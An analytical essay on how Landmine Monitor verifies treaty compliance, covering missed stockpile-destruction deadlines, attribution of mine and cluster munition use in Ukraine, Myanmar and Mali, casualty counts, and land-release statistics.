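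Finland held 15,509 mines retained for training at the end of 2024, more than any other member of the treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, expected it to complete its withdrawal early in 2026, and its government has said it intends to lay mines along the Russian border. In June 2025 Human Rights Watch urged Finland to destroy the training mines and not use them. Once a state has left, the treaty no longer bars it from using such mines as weapons or requires it to report what happened to them.

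### Missed stockpile deadlines

Stockpile deadlines are easier to check because a state that still has mines to destroy usually admits it. By 2025, 94 States Parties had declared their stockpiles destroyed, a total of more than 55 million mines. By Wareham's count, only Djibouti and Turkmenistan had missed the four-year limit up to the end of 2004. Djibouti was two days late. Turkmenistan had reported finishing on time, but Wareham presumably included it because of the mines it had kept.

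The serious failures came later, when four states, including Belarus, Greece and Ukraine, overran their stockpile destruction deadlines by years, according to Human Rights Watch. Belarus and Ukraine had millions of PFM mines, small Soviet-made scatterable mines filled with a toxic liquid explosive. Destroying them safely requires a plant with elaborate pollution controls. Belarus, which had more than three million, missed its deadline of 1 March 2008 and finished in April 2017.

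Greece had the same deadline but began destroying its mines almost eight months after that date. It shipped part of its stock of nearly 1.6 million to Bulgaria, where legal and contractual problems delayed the work for years. In October 2014, explosions killed 15 workers and demolished the Bulgarian plant that held the mines. Greece then promised to finish by the end of 2019 but missed that date too. In May 2023, it signed an agreement with a Croatian company. In its report for 2024, Greece listed 261,347 mines still in stock and 106,073 transferred to Croatia.

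In June 2025 Greece told the other members that work in Croatia had stopped at the start of the year while the company improved its facilities. Human Rights Watch understood the statement to mean that 35,000 mines had been destroyed since the previous November. It asked Greece to report how many mines the company had destroyed, not only how many it had received. The difference matters because the mines in the Bulgarian plant in 2014 had also left Greece to be destroyed.

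Ukraine's deadline for destroying its stockpile was 1 June 2010. It has destroyed about 3.4 million mines and has reported the same number remaining, 3,364,433, since 2020. That figure includes 605 mines stored in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. In June 2024 Ukraine told the other members that it could not take an inventory of its remaining PFM mines until Russian forces had left the country. Some of the depots may be in occupied territory or may have been bombed, and nobody can currently confirm the reported figure.

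That December, ICBL (2025) reminded governments that Greece and Ukraine were the only two members with stockpiles left to destroy. The Monitor has documented both violations year after year. Members have responded with action plans asking the late states for a timetable, and no member used the formal procedure in Article 8 in the treaty's first twenty years. Human Rights Watch, which defends this approach, calls it "cooperative compliance", meaning that governments assume goodwill and help a struggling state to finish. The approach seems to have suited Belarus, whose difficulty was technical, but members have so far waited 17 years for Greece to finish.

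### The same checks for cluster munitions

The Monitor uses transparency reports under the Convention on Cluster Munitions in much the same way, and that treaty's reporting rules make some of the comparisons easier. States must report their submunitions as well as the weapons that carry them, which removes the ambiguity over whether to count containers or their contents that hid most of Turkmenistan's mines. A state that keeps cluster munitions for training must also report in detail on their planned and actual use. The Mine Ban Treaty did not require this detail, and campaigners had to get a request for it into an action plan seven years after the negotiations.

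Late destruction is less clear-cut under the newer treaty because it allows extensions. A state in Greece's position could stay within the rules by applying for one before its deadline. Researchers then have to judge whether the reasons and timetable in the request are credible, as well as whether the date has passed.

### False declarations that leave no trace

Each of these checks needs something to compare a report with. Sixty-seven States Parties have declared that they never had antipersonnel mines, apart in some cases from a few for training. There is no particular reason to doubt most of these declarations, but the Monitor has little to test them against. A government that declares zero every year while keeping mines in a guarded depot will file reports that are consistent with one another. The Monitor caught Nigeria because a depot exploded in the middle of a city and someone photographed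 the debris.

Wareham noted that governments often borrowed wording from the Monitor's entry on their country when they filled in the official forms. This probably made their reports fuller, but it also means that when a government's report and the Monitor's entry agree, one may have been the source for the other.

For years, officials in Libya, which has never joined the treaty, falsely said that the country no longer had any stockpile of antipersonnel mines. During the 2011 uprising, government forces abandoned huge weapons depots. According to Human Rights Watch, the contents of the depots showed that Libya had received hundreds of thousands of antipersonnel and antivehicle mines from suppliers including Belgium, Brazil, China and the former Yugoslavia. By then Gaddafi's forces were using mines in the war, and many of the mines left in the depots ended up with militias, criminal groups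 and civilians.

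## Establishing whether a state has used banned weapons

Libya could hide its stockpile for years, but a mine in use eventually injures someone or turns up in a clearance operation. Working out what happened is harder. The Mine Ban Treaty covers only devices that a person can set off, so researchers have to establish how the device worked. They also have to determine whose forces laid it and at least roughly when, because a new mine may be a violation, while one left over from an earlier war calls for clearance. They do most of this from a distance because the Monitor keeps its researchers out of war zones.

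### Where the evidence comes from

The footnotes of *Landmine Monitor 2025* are the best guide to how the International Campaign to Ban Landmines investigates mine use. The chapter on use relies mainly on news reports, government statements, other organisations' investigations, and posts on X and Telegram. It also draws on emails, interviews and written submissions from local groups. The Karen Human Rights Group, for example, sends the Campaign a yearly submission on mine use in Myanmar, and some of the villagers who contribute withhold the name of their community for safety. The researchers also search ACLED, the conflict database they use to count casualties, for explosions that suggest new mine-laying.

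Even good testimony may not show who laid a mine. A Rohingya woman told the Monitor that she and her brother each paid 10,000 kyats, less than five dollars, to the Arakan Army, an armed group that had taken over Myanmar's border with Bangladesh. Its soldiers then showed them a safe way across. The soldiers evidently knew where the mines were, but someone else could have laid them. Villagers had previously blamed Myanmar's army for new mines on that border.

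Occasionally the people responsible admit using the weapons. In July 2019 an official in Myanmar's defence ministry told the Monitor that small army units lay mines around their positions when they are under attack. The official said soldiers also mine infrastructure such as microwave towers and warn any villagers nearby. Myanmar has never joined the treaty, so it had much less to lose by admitting this than a State Party would. Maoist insurgents in India have also announced mined areas and accepted responsibility for a mine that killed a villager.

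Some of the Monitor's member organisations work close to the fighting. Human Rights Watch began interviewing people in the Izium district of eastern Ukraine on 19 September 2022, nine days after Ukrainian forces started the counteroffensive that recaptured it, and the Monitor could then use the results. The Monitor can therefore draw on evidence from war zones despite its rule against reporting from them, but some of its most important findings depend on where another organisation decides to send its staff.

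### What the device was and when someone laid it

A clear photograph is often enough to identify a mine's model. The small, scatterable PFM-1, for example, has a distinctive shape. But the model does not always show whether the use was illegal. The treaty permits soldiers to detonate the Soviet-designed MON and OZM-72 mines by command, but forbids using them with a tripwire or seismic fuze that lets the victim set them off. For these types, researchers need to see the fuze or hear from someone who saw it.

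Local media in Myanmar blur the same distinction, often writing "landmine" for any device that resistance groups plant, including the many roadside bombs that a fighter detonates by command. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 91 incidents in which devices on the edges of roads exploded as motor scooters passed. It judged that these were probably antipersonnel mines because they nearly always injured people and seldom killed them. That is a reasonable inference about so many incidents, but the same reasoning would be weak for any one of them.

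Factory markings show the earliest date a weapon could have been used. A canister found with Russian POM-3 mines in Ukraine carried a 2021 production date, so the mines could not have been left over from the fighting in 2014. Markings don't help to date the use of old stock, which an army may fire decades after it was made. Corrosion and soil can narrow the range of dates. In the Thai-Cambodian border dispute, a specialist judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

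When nobody has examined the mine, researchers often use the victim's routine to infer when it was laid. If someone steps on a mine on land that people had been working safely, somebody has probably laid it recently. In March 2025, for example, a woman in Myanmar's Kayah state was badly injured while collecting garlic in her own field. The Monitor applies the same reasoning to Iran, where communities near the borders with Pakistan and Afghanistan describe visits by the Revolutionary Guards, followed by explosions on ground used by farmers and fuel carriers.

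Researchers who reason this way can mistake old mines for new ones, because both mines and people move. In July 2024 the South Korean military reported that monsoon rain had already washed some North Korean mines out of position. On the Myanmar-Bangladesh border, the number of victims rose in early 2025 partly because displaced people were trying to go home, and their routes may have crossed old minefields. The researchers acknowledged that it was unclear how recently the mines there had been laid, and that the Iranian mines were also difficult to date.

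### Whose forces laid it

Attribution is easiest when only one side has the weapon. Russia alone uses the POM-3, and Ukraine has never stockpiled the PMN-4. The PMN-2 and POM-2 are weaker evidence of Russian use, because the argument relies on Ukraine having destroyed its own stocks in 2003 and 2018. It assumes that Ukraine's declarations were complete and that its troops have not captured any of these mines since. One of the footnotes on the PMN-4 cites a social media post by Mark Hiznay, a member of the Monitor's own ban policy team, who drew the same conclusion from a photograph of mines that deminers had cleared. The inference is sound, but the footnote adds no independent support for it.

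Both Russia and Ukraine hold the PFM-1 mine, so finding one doesn't show who scattered it. It is also hard to tell who laid mines in Myanmar. Photographs show that armed groups captured army-made mines every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in almost every part of the country. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines takes this as a sign of extensive use by the army. It may be, but mines captured in a storeroom had not been laid, and every capture gives the army's opponents more army-made mines to lay.

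Much of the available evidence comes from one side of a war. In Myanmar, media close to the army report incidents blamed on its opponents, media close to the resistance report incidents blamed on the army, and very few outlets report both. When only one side has reported an explosion, researchers have no opposing account to compare it with.

For Colombia, the Monitor uses the government's database, although the government is fighting the groups it accuses. Officials recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024. They attributed 708 to dissidents of the former FARC guerrillas and left 77 unattributed for lack of evidence. Their willingness to leave cases open is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders still have to trust their judgement on the other 930.

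The evidence against North Korea comes largely from the South Korean military, which reported North Korean soldiers laying mines beside a cross-border railway line from December 2023, on three roads through the Demilitarized Zone in April 2024, and later in the surrounding hills. South Korea also broadcast news of the mines across the border by loudspeaker, so the reports were useful to it. Still, its military reported similar activity repeatedly over a year and a half, including explosions that killed or injured North Korean troops. Chinese border officials, who had no obvious reason to help South Korea, separately warned residents about mines that might have shifted along China's border with North Korea. The Monitor lists North Korea as a new user, probably correctly.

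### The scale of wording

After weighing the evidence, the researchers must decide how firmly to word a finding. The preface to the 2025 edition describes the Monitor's sources, but neither it nor *What we do*, a general description of the Monitor's work, sets out a standard of proof. Neither text defines "credible" or "confirmed", or gives the number of sources a finding needs. The researchers may have an internal rule, but readers of the annual report do not see it. UN commissions of inquiry normally state their standard of proof, such as "reasonable grounds".

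A rough scale can be reconstructed from the 2025 reports and published accounts of the 2026 ones. The order below, from firmest to weakest, is an interpretation.

| Wording | Example | Evidence and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of use | Russia in Ukraine; Myanmar's army | Mine types, factory marks and soldiers' own posts for Russia; captured mines and an official's admission for Myanmar |
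| "Credible information" | Ukraine around Izium, 2022 | Interviews, rocket remains and a UN inquiry; Ukraine has reported no result from its own investigation |
| "Increasing indications" | Ukraine, 2024–2025 | Posts by combatants on both sides; exact locations unverified |
| Allegation with a denial | Cambodia, 2025 | Thailand's evidence; no independent inquiry |
| Not verified, or user not confirmed | Israel in Lebanon; northern Mali (both cluster munitions) | Reports or images, with little or no access |

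The Monitor does not apply the scale consistently. In the opening paragraph of its 2025 chapter on use, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines says it "identified new use" by Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. In the major findings of the same edition, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports only "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use. The country entry on Iran uses much weaker terms than "identified", referring to "new alleged use" and "possible recent placement".

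The summary also states without qualification that armed groups in and around the Sahel used mines in nine countries. A footnote to the chapter explains that the researchers grouped these countries because reporting was scarce, incidents seemed sporadic and access was too poor for independent verification.

The country entries therefore tend to be worded more cautiously than the lists, which journalists and diplomats are most likely to read. This is probably because a list has no room for degrees of certainty, but the difference matters a good deal to a government named on one. Half a page of definitions and a column in the list giving the grade of each finding would fix most of the problem.

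### Izium, 2022

Russian forces held the city of Izium from 1 April to 10 September 2022. In the three weeks from 19 September, Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people in the district, including witnesses, victims, doctors, first responders and Ukrainian deminers. All of them had seen mines on the ground, knew someone a mine had injured, or had been warned about mines during the occupation. In a report published on 31 January 2023, the organisation concluded that Uragan rockets had scattered PFM mines around Russian military facilities in the area, causing at least 11 civilian casualties.

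Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies had PFM mines, so the type of weapon did not show who had used it. The dates and locations were better evidence. The mines landed close to Russian positions, in territory Russia held at the time. That makes Ukraine the obvious suspect, although Russian forces could in principle have mined their own surroundings.

In March 2023 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Ukrainian forces had likely used rocket-delivered antipersonnel mines in attacks in Izium between March and September 2022. The commission was a second body with its own investigators, so the case became much harder to dismiss as one organisation's mistake.

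Handwriting on a rocket provided some of the evidence that Ukrainian forces had used PFM mines. In May 2023 someone clearing explosives in the Kharkiv region posted photographs of two warhead sections from Uragan rockets of a type that carries only PFM mines, 312 to a rocket. One section had the Ukrainian word for "from" written on it, followed by a word in Latin letters connected with an organisation in Kyiv. Human Rights Watch found that the person thought to run that organisation, which had donated money to the war effort, had posted a photograph of the same section in August 2022. The handwriting, batch, year and factory markings all matched. The rockets dated from 1986, so their age did not show when they were fired, but a Russian crew is most unlikely to have launched one with that message on it.

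Ukraine has never flatly denied the Izium allegation. In January 2023 its foreign ministry promised that the "competent authorities" would study the report, and in June 2023 it promised to look into the matter. A year later its delegation told the other members of the treaty that the security service had opened a pre-trial investigation into mine use by "unidentified military personnel". It also said that Ukraine continued to comply fully with the treaty. In private the delegates told campaigners that nobody could say definitively who was responsible until the investigation ended. These statements would allow Ukraine to admit eventually that some soldiers used the mines without accepting that the state had authorised it.

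The International Campaign to Ban Landmines said there was "credible information" that Ukrainian forces had used the mines. Elsewhere in the same chapter it refers to "well-documented allegations", and the heading over the account is "Use of antipersonnel mines by Ukrainian forces in 2022 in Izium". The heading, which states the use as fact, fits the evidence best. Field interviews, a UN inquiry and physical remains with a traceable inscription are more evidence than the chapter has for most of the findings it states without qualification.

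The caution is understandable when a State Party has said it is investigating, but it also means that a government can prevent firmer wording by never finishing its investigation. Human Rights Watch was still waiting for an update in June 2026, three years after Ukraine's public commitment, according to its *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026).

### Ukraine's later use

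The evidence for 2024 and 2025 differs in that most of it comes from the combatants and no field team collected it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists it item by item.

- In January 2025 Ukrainian soldiers posted pictures of themselves handling American artillery shells, each of which carries 36 antipersonnel mines. In June, Russian channels showed mines of the same kind on the ground in the Kursk and Kharkiv regions.
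- In February a video on an account associated with a Ukrainian drone battalion appeared to show drones dropping antipersonnel mines on Russian trenches.
- In April a Ukrainian commander on the Zaporizhzhia front told *Le Monde* about the homemade mines that his unit called "ginger cookies". The deputy director of Ukraine's Humanitarian Demining Center, quoted in the same article, saw no reason to stop laying mines.
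- In May a Ukrainian soldier described the "K2", a mine with four tripwires that drones drop, and a Russian soldier explained how an OZM-72 with a motion detector worked, alleging that Ukrainian forces had dropped it.

These items differ in strength as evidence. Russian posts would prove little by themselves, because Russia has a strong motive to accuse Ukraine. Posts by Ukrainian units are stronger because they incriminate the people who made them, though soldiers exaggerate for an audience and some were raising money. The American shells are perhaps the best case, since each side supplied part of the evidence without meaning to help the other. The United States had announced the transfer, Ukrainians showed the shells, and Russians later showed the mines, which they would not have had unless they had captured them.

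The researchers add that they could not verify exactly where the mines in these examples fell. An unverified location makes it harder to rule out staged or mislabelled footage, but it would not make a real attack legal, because the treaty bans use everywhere. A more practical weakness is that several of the videos reached the Monitor through a single X account that reposts combat footage, so an error by that account's owner could affect more than one item.

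In June 2026 Human Rights Watch cited indications from multiple sources that Ukraine was using and making mines, and said these acts would be clear violations "if confirmed". Five months later, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which Landmine Monitor "found" that Ukraine had been using mines. The firmer wording may reflect better evidence, or the reporter may have taken it from a list that omitted the qualifications. By then Ukraine had also declared the treaty suspended, so it had less reason to deny using mines.

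Mine Action Review, a separate research project that mainly tracks clearance, does not hesitate to allege violations. On the Ukraine page of its *Anti-Personnel Mines*, it accuses the country of violating the treaty more seriously than any member before it, by using, making and stockpiling mines. It adds that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. Both projects cover the same war using much of the same public evidence, so at least part of the gap between "indications" and "violations" must come from the writers' thresholds, which readers of either project cannot see.

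### Yemen, 2011

Establishing use is much easier when a government admits it, as Yemen's did. During the 2011 uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid antipersonnel mines at Bani Jarmooz, northeast of the capital, Sanaa. Yemen was a State Party to the Mine Ban Treaty. The allegations became public in 2013, and that November the prime minister's office acknowledged a violation, so there was no need to argue about corrosion, stockpiles or who controlled the area.

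The admission took about two years and came after Saleh had left office. The new leaders were conceding something that had happened under their predecessor, which is much easier than admitting to their own violation. Ukraine's government is being asked to incriminate its own army during an invasion, so its silence is weak evidence of innocence. The Monitor would therefore be unwise to treat an admission as the usual way to reach a confirmed finding.

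### Cluster munitions in Mali

The Monitor accepts that someone used cluster munitions in Mali but has not been able to establish who. On 19 May 2026 the Front de Libération de l'Azawad, an armed group in the north, condemned their use in the Timbuktu and Kidal regions and said it had kept unexploded remnants as evidence. Photographs and videos circulated online, and several media outlets reported the story. Mine Action Review identifies the munition as Russian. Army statements did not specify which munitions the army had used. No humanitarian organisation was working in the affected areas, and the fighting kept out nearly all journalists and independent investigators.

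The photographs can support an identification of the weapon, but one of the parties to the war has had custody of the evidence. The weapon's Russian origin doesn't establish who used it either, because Mali's army has bought Russian weapons and fought alongside Russian fighters, and the munition could have come from either. An independent specialist might learn more from the remnants if the group handed them over, especially if their markings matched a known delivery.

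Who used the weapons matters because Mali has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and Russia has not. If Malian forces were responsible, this would be the first confirmed use by a State Party. If Russian personnel were responsible, Mali would still face questions about whether it had helped them, which the convention also forbids.

The campaign's members describe this differently. Human Rights Watch writes that no State Party has made any "confirmed use" since 2008 and that nobody could confirm who was responsible in Mali. Mines Action Canada (2026) also calls for further investigation into which combatants were to blame. But Handicap International's German summary of the same report, *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), gives as its first finding on use that there have been no reports or allegations of new use by States Parties. The Landmine and Cluster Munition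 Monitor (2025) used the same sentence a year earlier, when it caused no difficulty, and it was probably carried over. The claim is hard to reconcile with an open inquiry into an attack inside a State Party, so the word "confirmed" is safer.

### What access does to the record

The Monitor treated Iran's use of cluster munitions as more firmly established in its 2026 edition than in its 2025 edition. In 2025, the Cluster Munition Coalition wrote of "alleged use" by Iran, and UN News attributed the claim about a missile attack that June to Israel. In 2026, the Monitor stated without qualification that Iran had used the weapons repeatedly against Israel. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that the Monitor cited three attacks, which killed at least eight people and injured dozens.

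The new finding concerns new attacks, for which investigators had far more evidence. According to Ynet's *HRW says Iran’s cluster munition strikes on Israel*, Human Rights Watch reviewed about 50 videos and five photographs that people had posted in the first three weeks of March, examined six photographs of unexploded submunitions, and interviewed witnesses. It linked impacts in several towns, up to 13 kilometres apart, to what was probably a single missile.

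The Monitor has not been able to verify allegations that Israel used cluster munitions. Its 2025 edition noted unverified reports of their use in Gaza and southern Lebanon. A year later Nicolo Scarpat, one of its policy researchers, told The National that the Monitor could not independently verify allegations made since 2023 about Lebanon and Palestine, or allegations of Israeli or American use in Iran in 2026. Handicap International also lists as unverified the claims that Pakistan used cluster munitions in Afghanistan and that the Houthis used them in Israel.

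The claims about the Houthis also concern attacks on Israel, yet they remain unverified, which is evidence against the bias some readers will suspect in this apparently uneven treatment. Ukraine is a better comparison. In its 2025 findings, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor stated as fact that Ukrainian forces had used cluster munitions inside Ukraine, but treated their use inside Russia as reported and unverified. The army and the weapon were the same, but independent observers could check the claims only inside Ukraine.

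A list of confirmed users partly reflects where investigators can work. A government that keeps out journalists and researchers can keep allegations against it unverified for years. The Monitor reduces this effect by also publishing unverified claims, but readers who skip them will get a distorted picture.

### Replies and revisions

The Monitor gives accused governments a right of reply, which is supposed to catch mistakes before publication. The 2025 chapter on use includes Cambodia's denial and a fairly full account of Ukraine's position. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines assembled that account from a ministry comment on the Human Rights Watch report, speeches at treaty meetings and a conversation with the delegation in Geneva. These sources show what Ukraine was prepared to say in public, but they do not replace a written answer to specific questions about a particular rocket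 or unit.

The entries on new use by Russia, Iran and North Korea contain no government reply to the allegations. The chapter does not record whether the researchers wrote to those governments and got no answer, or did not write because they expected none. If they did write, a line in each entry giving the date of the letter and noting the lack of an answer would show that the government chose not to respond.

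The Monitor can also state a finding with less certainty when a country denies it and the Monitor cannot test the denial. The Cluster Munition Coalition reported in 2025 that Ukraine "may have acquired" cluster munitions from countries other than the United States, and that the countries concerned had denied it. The following year, the Monitor reported press accounts of a Greek plan to send some through the Czech Republic, a State Party, but said it could not confirm the delivery.

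The Monitor sometimes revises its findings after publication. According to Handicap International, the 2026 edition added Ukraine to the list of cluster munition producers because newly examined evidence suggested that it had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019.

Withdrawn accusations would help readers judge the Monitor's method, because they would show how often it goes wrong. The 2025 chapter on use doesn't list earlier findings that the Monitor has retracted or downgraded. Finding them would mean comparing 28 editions country by country. If a later edition omitted a finding without explanation, the evidence might have been discredited, or the editors might only have lacked space.

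## Counting casualties and contaminated land

To record a casualty, the Monitor has to establish that a mine or leftover munition hurt someone, but not who used it. That is easier than investigating use, but researchers must do it thousands of times a year, often in countries where nobody keeps a proper register. The figures on mined land come mostly from governments, many of which don't know how much of their territory is contaminated.

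### Who counts as a casualty

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts civilians, soldiers and deminers killed or injured by any explosive item that goes off because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. These items include antivehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows, and explosive remnants of war such as unexploded shells. The count excludes people killed or injured by air strikes, artillery or bombs that a fighter sets off on command. The Monitor reports casualties of cluster munition attacks separately, in *Cluster Munition Monitor*, but the main count includes people who later set off an unexploded bomblet.

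The annual total therefore includes casualties from devices other than banned mines. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 and improvised mines 2,077, together 58 per cent of the total. Most of the rest came from explosive remnants of war (1,431) and mines of unspecified type (761). The researchers believe that a person could trigger most of the improvised mines, which would make those illegal too, but they can rarely tell after an explosion how sensitive the fuze was.

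The broad definition is justified because a count limited to mines would leave out more than half of all the children recorded. Among casualties of known age, children made up three-quarters of those from explosive remnants of war.

The percentages reported for children have different bases. The 46 per cent for 2024 is a share of civilian casualties whose age was known. The 1,701 children were 27 per cent of all casualties, and the Monitor had no age for 2,208 people. For 2025, ABC News reported that half of the civilian casualties were children. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a news item from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, broadened this to half of "all those affected".

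The 2025 edition reported that children made up over 40 per cent of all civilian casualties since 1999. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition gives 36 per cent of those whose age was known. Adding a year in which half the casualties were children should have raised the share, so either the Monitor recalculated it or one of the figures is wrong.

### Where the records come from

The Monitor's sources for casualty data vary by country. Five States Parties, including Afghanistan and Cambodia, gave it records detailed enough to show which casualties had received safety training before the accident. For Ukraine and Yemen, it relied mainly on media reports and the conflict database ACLED.

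Every source of casualty data misses people. Hospitals have no record of people who die before reaching them, and demining groups hear mostly about casualties in the districts where they work. Newspapers are more likely to report an explosion that kills several people than one that injures a single person. A high proportion of deaths among recorded casualties can be a sign that many injuries are missing. In the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's preliminary data for 2025, 37 per cent of recorded casualties in Syria had died, compared with 7 per cent in Colombia. The type of explosive and the quality of emergency care probably explain part of this gap, but unrecorded injuries would produce the same pattern.

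Combining sources can lead to double counting, because two reports of one explosion may give different dates or spell the village's name differently. To find duplicates, researchers normally compare the date, place, number of victims and any names. The casualty chapter of the 2025 edition does not explain how the Monitor matches reports or how many duplicates it removed. This omission matters because "at least 6,279" is a minimum only if nobody is counted twice.

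Even so, the total is very probably too low. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines acknowledges that many casualties go unrecorded every year, especially in wars, when there may be no working system to record them. Eritrea has more than 20 square kilometres of mined land and North Korea has laid over a million mines in the Demilitarized Zone, yet neither country had any recorded casualties in 2024, most likely because nobody reported them.

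### Checking the count against other records

Scholars do not seem to have compared the Monitor's casualty data with other records, but the 2025 edition includes two comparisons. The Monitor recorded 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, and the UN human rights office recorded 283. In Yemen, the Monitor recorded 265 and the Civilian Impact Monitoring Project, which tracks harm to civilians there, recorded 260.

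The International Campaign to Ban Landmines suggests that all these projects suffer from the same shortage of data, so it doesn't treat the agreement between their figures as proof that they are complete. The Ukrainian figures support this. The UN's number comes from a series on the protection of civilians, whereas the Monitor's count is supposed to include soldiers. Two armies have been fighting across dense minefields, so a difference of ten suggests that almost all the military casualties are missing from the Monitor's count.

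Comparing names would be more informative than comparing totals. If two lists are independent, multiplying their lengths and dividing by the number of people on both gives a rough estimate of the true total. With lists of 293 and 283 people, an overlap of 250 would imply about 330 casualties, and an overlap of 100 would imply about 830. Lists that draw on the same news reports are not independent, so they would overlap too much and make the estimate too low. But even a rough estimate would show whether the Monitor is missing a tenth of casualties or most of them.

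Early estimates of the global toll tried to include unrecorded casualties. A common figure in the late 1990s was 26,000 casualties a year, and later estimates ranged from 15,000 to 20,000. The 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024 include only known cases, so comparing that count with the 26,000 estimate does not establish a fall of three-quarters. From 1999 to 2024 the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties, an average of nearly 6,400 a year. The 2024 count is close to that average, though the Monitor's coverage changed a good deal over the period.

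### How Myanmar's figure went from 745 to 1,891

In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor published preliminary 2025 figures of 1,602 casualties in Syria and 745 in Myanmar. The final report in November left Syria's figure unchanged but raised Myanmar's to 1,891.

The difference comes from the sources. The June figure for Myanmar came from UNICEF alone, and the researchers' own count, compiled later from several sources, was two and a half times as high. The Syrian figure did not change, presumably because its sources were already complete or because nobody found more.

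The June figure for Myanmar was 63 per cent lower than the country's 2,029 casualties in 2024, while the final figure was 7 per cent lower. If the final report had kept UNICEF's number for Myanmar, the world total for 2025 would have been 5,783, a fall of 8 per cent from 2024 instead of a rise of 10 per cent.

The Monitor labelled the June data as preliminary and named UNICEF as the single source, but only in a note at the end. The table ranked Syria far ahead of Myanmar, but the final figures reversed that order. It would have been safer to leave Myanmar out of the ranking until its data were ready.

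### The rise in 2025

The Monitor recorded 7,093 casualties for 2020, 5,544 for 2021, 4,709 for 2022, 5,757 for 2023, 6,279 for 2024 and 6,929 for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, recorded casualties rose by 650 overall. They rose by 587 in Syria, fell by 138 in Myanmar and rose by 201 in the rest of the world combined.

Most of the increase in recorded casualties in Syria probably reflects real harm. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, many people returned home across contaminated land. The UN's humanitarian office counted 463 casualties between that December and the end of February 2025, or about five a day, compared with the Monitor's 2024 average of under three. Recording seldom improves quickly enough to explain such a rise. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a Monitor researcher, told the Associated Press that Syria was a "post-war crisis" and attributed the figure to people returning.

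Better recording may still have contributed. In the first half of 2025, clearance organisations identified 141 minefields in northwest Syria alone, and teams looking for mines also hear about victims. But more thorough recording should pick up more minor injuries and so lower the proportion of deaths, and there is no sign of that. The proportion was 34 per cent in the UN's winter count and 37 per cent in the Monitor's preliminary count for the whole year.

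Myanmar's small decline means very little, because the difference between the two years is only 138 casualties, while the choice of sources for 2025 changed the figure by 1,146. The earlier rise, from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, is too large to dismiss and fits the evidence of more mine-laying, but the Monitor hasn't published enough about each year's sources to rule out that better recording contributed to it. UNICEF's annual figures would be a useful check if UNICEF hasn't changed its method.

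Palestine had 319 casualties in the preliminary data for 2025, up from no more than 100 in 2024. That increase alone is larger than the net rise outside Syria and Myanmar. The global toll therefore probably rose in 2025, mainly because of two places, but the 10 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks.

Most of the increase in the 2025 casualty total came from people returning to land where the fighting had largely stopped. Human Rights Watch linked the total to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines, and new use does account for many of the casualties in Myanmar.

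### Released land and cleared land

Governments divide contaminated land into confirmed hazardous areas, where there is direct evidence of mines, and suspected hazardous areas. They can take land off the list in three ways, and land removed in any of these ways is called "released".

| Method | What it involves | Land released in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Non-technical survey: people review records and interview residents, and find no good reason for suspicion | 863.13 km² |
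| Reduction | Technical survey: teams enter the area with detectors or other tools and rule out part of it | 63.95 km² |
| Clearance | Deminers search the area and destroy what they find | 168.49 km² |
| Method not fully separated | Some of the land in Afghanistan and Croatia | 19.25 km² |
| Total | | 1,114.82 km² |

In the Monitor's figures for States Parties with clearance deadlines, the total was 61 per cent higher than in 2023, but the area cleared was 40 per cent lower, so a government or journalist could accurately quote either number.

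Ethiopia accounted for more than half of the 2024 total. It cancelled 599.67 km² by cleaning up its database and doing follow-up assessments on site, and released 0.44 km² by clearance and technical survey. Without Ethiopia's cancellations, the total would be about 515 km², a quarter less than the 694 km² released in 2023. This comparison makes 2024 look slightly worse than it should, because the 2023 figure includes cancellations too.

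Cancelling land is useful because it costs far less than clearance, lets people farm land they had been afraid to use, and stops deminers from spending months on fields without mines. But it mostly corrects an earlier overestimate of contaminated land rather than reducing the risk from mines.

Area cleared is not a very good measure of danger removed either. Somalia found four antipersonnel mines in the 0.68 km² it cleared in 2024. Thailand released less land than the year before but destroyed more mines, because its teams had reached denser minefields.

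The researchers sometimes have to choose between conflicting official figures. Sri Lanka reported 68,834 destroyed mines in its answer to the Monitor's questionnaire and far fewer in its transparency report. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines used the lower figure but warned that it looked too low and the questionnaire figure too high. It also left out the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim to have destroyed 1,550,499 explosive remnants of war, because the number seemed unrealistic. The footnotes give both rejected figures.

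### Ten-year deadlines that keep moving

The treaty's ten-year limit covers suspected land too, so survey can move a state closer to finishing or further away. Cambodia released about 100 km² in 2024. That year, local people expanding their farms into new areas found evidence of mines, and operators recorded another 466 suspected areas covering 75.81 km². Between the end of 2023 and March 2025, Cambodia's total fell by only about 11 km², to 424 km².

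A country that declares its mine clearance complete may later find more mined areas. Nigeria, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania did so after declaring completion in 2011, 2012 and 2018 respectively, and received new deadlines.

In October 2025, 32 States Parties had a clearance deadline, and only two were still working towards their original one. The others had requested up to six extensions each, and 26 states had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. In 2014, States Parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five states have completed clearance since then. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that Croatia is now officially free of known mines.

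The amount of contaminated land a state has left is a poor guide to how long it will need to clear it. Ecuador had about one hectare remaining when it asked for its fifth extension, of two years, because it had moved money to deal with an internal armed conflict and natural disasters. Niger has 0.18 km² left and a deadline at the end of 2029, but released no land in 2024. Eritrea missed its 2020 deadline and now has until the end of 2027, with plans to submit a detailed work plan in March of that year.

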